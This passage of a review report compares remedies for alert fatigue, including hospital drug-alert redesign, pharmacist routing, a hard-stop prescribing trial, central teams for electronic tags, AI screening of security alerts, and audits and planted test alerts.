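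An alert can also show how likely it is to be true, or the evidence behind it. In the chemical plant experiments by Manzey and colleagues, when students could quickly check alarms they distrusted, most did not ignore them, at least until they had too much other work. On a ward, the check would have to be nearly as quick, such as a glance at a short heart tracing displayed beside the alarm. Any likelihood shown also has to be right for the particular patient, not just for the hospital's average patient.

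Clinicians often ask for alerts they can adjust themselves, as they did in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*. This could spare them many useless interruptions, but two patients with the same prescription could then get different protection if one doctor had switched a warning off and the other had not.

### Sending the alert to a pharmacist

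Sending some alerts to pharmacists, who then advised the prescriber, was the only change that appeared to raise acceptance. Hussain and colleagues compared 15 studies of pop-ups with seven studies of other methods. Prescribers accepted 38.67 percent of the advice from pop-ups and 61.57 percent of the advice from other methods, a statistically significant difference. Four of the seven studies of other methods used pharmacists, two used warnings sent by fax or post, and one let the prescriber choose when to run the check.

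Pharmacists could help by discarding irrelevant alerts before a doctor sees them. Doctors already consult them about difficult prescriptions. Hussain and colleagues also suggest that doctors take advice better from a polite colleague than from an alert in red capital letters.

The comparison has serious weaknesses. The pharmacists' alerts covered areas such as antibiotics and doses for patients with poor kidney function, where the advice may be easier to accept. The systems also ran in different hospitals, without random assignment.

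Acceptance can also rise just because pharmacists pass on less advice. Suppose doctors receive 100 alerts and change 39 prescriptions. If a pharmacist passes on only 40 of those alerts and doctors change 25 prescriptions, acceptance rises from 39 to 62.5 percent even though fewer prescriptions change. Patients are better off only if the pharmacist passed on the alerts that mattered.

The way researchers count acceptance can change the measured rate as much as a remedy does. Three studies in the review counted it twice, first from clicks in the pop-up and then from the patient's record. Using the record raised the rate from 18 to 47 percent in one study, from 26 to 41 percent in another and from 40 to 66 percent in the third. The second count includes doctors who dismiss a pop-up and change the prescription afterwards, but it also includes doctors who would have made the same change without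 any alert. A hospital that switched from counting clicks to checking records could therefore seem to have solved much of its problem without changing any alerts.

Sending alerts to pharmacists also moves the work to them. If they receive every alert for a whole hospital, they can become fatigued too, and patients may wait longer for an answer.

### Blocking the order

A "hard stop" prevents a doctor from going ahead until they take a further step, such as phoning the pharmacy. In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe a randomised trial, published with their colleagues in 2010, that tested a hard stop. The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and Bactrim, an antibiotic combination. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed.

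Nearly 2,000 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals took part, most of them junior doctors. For half of them, a pop-up blocked any order that would combine the two drugs. They could override it by calling the pharmacist or stating on screen that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. The other half got a warning call from a pharmacist, which was already normal practice.

| | Blocking alert | Pharmacist's call |
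|---|---|---|
| Orders that set off an alert, or would have | 194 | 148 |
| Clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes | 57.2% | 13.5% |
| Patients with a harmful delay or omission that researchers linked to the alert | 4 | – |

The alert clearly changed what clinicians did. Its effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined steadily, though the two groups still differed at the end. Clinicians claimed the pneumonia exemption for only seven alerts, so false claims of it can't explain the decline.

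The four patients in the last row got drugs they needed late or not at all. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, never received it as a preventive treatment. The other two waited one day and three days for warfarin. The hospital's ethics board stopped the trial early because of these cases. The board had earlier questioned whether it was ethical to withhold the alert from half the clinicians, because it was so sure the alert would work.

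About one in 13 of the 52 patients affected by the alert had a delay or omission. Those patients' medical records showed no infection or clot that the delay or omission could have caused. But Strom and Schinnar could not say how many bleeds the alert prevented, because nobody had reviewed the records of patients who received both drugs. The trial therefore shows that a hard stop changes prescribing, but not whether patients were better or worse off overall.

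The measure of success also counted some of the harm as a benefit. The "desired response" was not reordering the drug within ten minutes, so it included cases where a clinician gave up on a drug the patient needed.

Blocking makes sense when the combination is almost always a mistake and a delay does little damage. It is worth doing if:

share of blocked orders that are wrong × harm prevented > share that are right × harm from the delay

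Strom said in HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good* that hard alerts "should be used extremely judiciously". His example of a justified use was an order for isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, for a pregnant woman. Very few such orders can be right, and acne treatment can be delayed.

### Monitoring centres for electronic tags

A central team, like the one in Massachusetts, can check tag alerts before they reach an officer. If the team works nights and weekends, the response to a cut strap no longer depends on office hours.

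Having a team screen alerts first helps if the officer's response improves enough to make up for the real breaches the team misses. If the team passes on 90 percent of real breaches and the officer acts on 90 percent of those, the officer acts on 81 percent of all real breaches. This is an improvement if the officer was overloaded and acted on only half of them before, but not if the officer had few alerts and already acted on 95 percent.

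None of the programmes described earlier has been compared with a similar one without a central team, but their records show some of the drawbacks. Cook County needed 153 new staff for its faster reviews. In England and Wales, the monitoring company can take more than a day to send officials the details of a breach. If a central team wrongly dismisses an alert as a device fault, the officer who knows the wearer has no chance to disagree.

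### AI that sorts security alerts

Security centres increasingly use AI to remove alerts that look harmless and rank the rest. Designers usually aim to remove as many alerts as possible while missing fewer than 2 percent of real threats, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*.

Suppose a security centre receives 10,000 alerts a day, one of them a real attack, and its analysts have time to examine 100. If they pick at random, they find one attack every 100 days on average. With a filter that removes 9,000 alerts and keeps 98 percent of attacks, the same analysts would find one about every ten days.

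Most of the evidence for such filters comes from detection scores, not from analysts' decisions. Of the survey's 87 core studies, 65 used public benchmarks and 13 used limited data or simulations. Only nine used real alerts or a working security centre, and the survey's authors had co-written four of those.

Even those nine studies provide little evidence on whether analysts made better decisions. For six of them, the main results the survey reports are workload, queue efficiency or detection scores. In one of these six, analysts labelled groups of similar events instead of single events, which cut their workload by about 90 percent. The seventh study measured a centre's alerts without changing anything. The eighth recorded what 45 analysts asked a language model over ten months, but not whether the answers improved their work.

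The ninth did measure people's performance. Microsoft ran a randomised trial of its security assistant with 149 novices, and those who had the assistant worked about 26 percent faster and were 7 percent more accurate than those who didn't. The participants knew whether they had the assistant, Microsoft sells the product, and nobody has independently repeated the trial.

High scores may also not carry over to another centre. Only one of the 87 studies tested its method in more than one environment. About two-thirds of the studies on filtering used a pair of public datasets that contain network traffic, not the alerts an analyst sees.

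AI can even slow analysts down. The survey proposes a simple measure of this:

speed-up = time by hand ÷ (time for the AI to answer + time to verify it + time to switch tasks + remaining work)

An alert that takes ten minutes by hand takes eleven with automation if the four parts of the process take one, four, one and five minutes. The easiest way to save time is to skip the four minutes of verification, but that replaces alert fatigue with automation bias.

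### How a filter can hide the inconsistency

If a filter removes a real alert before an analyst sees it, the number of ignored alerts falls, but the attack still gets no response. The alert doesn't count as ignored because nobody saw it, as with the disabled warning at Guam.

A fixed filter treats identical alerts the same way, but an attacker who learns which alerts it removes can keep attacking in ways that trigger only those alerts. The survey found that researchers seldom test filters against attackers who adapt this way.

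Filters can also be inconsistent. Two nearly identical alerts may fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and an alert that got through in March may be filtered out after engineers retrain the model in April. If the model learned from analysts' past decisions, it may also reproduce their habits.

Some designs vary the threshold on purpose. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes one for the sailor who watches a submarine's cybersecurity display. Software would estimate how busy the sailor is from what the vessel is doing, and hold back low-value alerts when the load is high. A torpedo in the water or more than 15 nearby contacts would count as a high load. The software would show more alerts when the submarine is connected to outside networks, because an intrusion is more likely then.

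The same minor alert could therefore reach the sailor on a quiet watch and stay hidden on a busy one. Letting the software decide may be better than leaving the choice to an exhausted person, because the software's rule is explicit and someone can inspect it. But it is an improvement only if the software identifies the important alerts well. Conklin and colleagues have not tested the design, and describe its central claim as a hypothesis.

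They would require the system to record everything it handled without the sailor and regularly send the sailor a sample to review. They warn that without such safeguards, the risk could move into an "unauditable gate".

A random sample of hidden alerts would rarely catch a mistake when attacks are this rare. The filter in the example above hides 9,000 alerts a day and one real attack every 50 days. An auditor who examined 100 randomly chosen hidden alerts a day would expect to find an attack about once in 12 years. Sampling the alerts closest to the threshold, or planting test attacks to see whether the filter hides them, would be more useful.

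### Remedies for inconsistency itself

Written response rules have the most support. The 2026 survey cites four papers that found security analysts were more consistent and got better results when they had a clear structure for investigations and modest changes were made to procedure. In the intensive care study mentioned earlier, nurses handled more alarms effectively after the unit introduced a manual, but still fewer than half of them.

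A rule makes people consistent even if it is a bad rule. Under Cook County's old 48-hour rule, staff could treat every absence the same way and still tell the judge too late. Rules should therefore state when staff may depart from them, and staff should record their reasons when they do.

Double review applies the noise audit described earlier to a small sample of alerts, because having two people judge every alert would double the work. If two officers disagree on 15 of 50 alerts, their manager knows there is a problem, but the review doesn't improve how officers handle alerts outside the sample. To do that, the manager has to find out why they disagree and change the rules or the training.

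The choice of cases to review also matters. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave small groups 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses. Reviewing borderline cases will uncover more errors per hour, but an organisation also needs a random sample to estimate the total number of errors.

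Audits of ignored alerts work better in hospitals than in security centres, because more of the ignored alerts matter. The Seoul reviewers needed to sample only 382 drug alerts to find some that doctors had wrongly ignored. But such reviews take a lot of expert time. Only eight of the studies that Hussain and colleagues examined included one, and half of those came from well-funded academic hospitals. An audit may also show that the alert is broken, in which case retraining the doctors would not help. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes an effort to develop a routine way to find and fix such alerts.

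Planted test alerts help when real events are too rare to test with, because the organisation can make as many as it needs and knows which ones should be caught. Airport scanners already insert images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags. With 50 planted attacks, a filter that misses 2 percent would miss one on average, and a filter that misses 10 percent would miss five. The same test works on people, as Anthropic's experiment with a planted dangerous command showed.

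That experiment measured attention but did not try to improve it. Regular tests might improve it by giving people more practice with threats, which helped in the experiment by Dutt and colleagues. But staff may learn to recognise the tests, and a false emergency on a ward would take a nurse away from a real patient.

Workload limits, such as the industrial targets, address overload most directly. An organization that set a limit for probation officers or security analysts would also have to decide what to do with the alerts above it. It could hire more staff, let the alerts wait, or drop the least important ones. If it doesn't decide, each officer or analyst will decide alone, and the inconsistency will return. As the Tennessee figures showed, capping the number of people each officer supervises does not necessarily keep the number of alerts manageable.

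### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Best evidence | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Tested, at least in part** | | |
| Remove low-value alerts | Before-and-after study: 13,000 fewer a month, little change in prescribing (Takizawa and colleagues) | Some removed alerts were useful |
| Raise thresholds | One hospital's oxygen alarms fell by 88% | More misses |
| Grade alerts by urgency | No visible rise in overall acceptance (Hussain and colleagues) | Too many alerts get the top grade |
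| Send alerts to pharmacists | Higher acceptance, but not from randomised comparisons (Hussain and colleagues) | Pharmacists become overloaded |
| Block the action | Randomised trial: 57% gave the desired response, against 14% (Strom and Schinnar) | Delays to urgent treatment |
| AI screening | 9 of 87 studies used real alerts or a working centre | Real alerts disappear unseen |
| Written response rules | Several studies found more consistent analysts | Everyone follows a bad rule |
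| **Mainly recommended** | | |
| Merge duplicates | 30 security studies, none in a working centre | People lose second chances to respond |
| Alarm-rate targets | Surveys and engineering experience | Managers delete useful alarms to meet the target |
| Central teams for tags | No comparison with similar programmes | Delays, and dismissals that officers never see |
| Load-aware thresholds | Untested design (Conklin and colleagues) | The same alert is shown or hidden depending on the shift |
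| Double review of a sample | Reveals disagreement; no test of whether it reduces it | The rest of the alerts stay unprotected |
| Audits of ignored alerts | Find wrong overrides in hospitals | Expensive, and nearly useless for very rare events |
| Planted test alerts | Measure attention; effect on later responses unclear | Staff recognise the fakes or neglect real cases |
| Workload limits | No trial | Nobody decides what happens to the excess |
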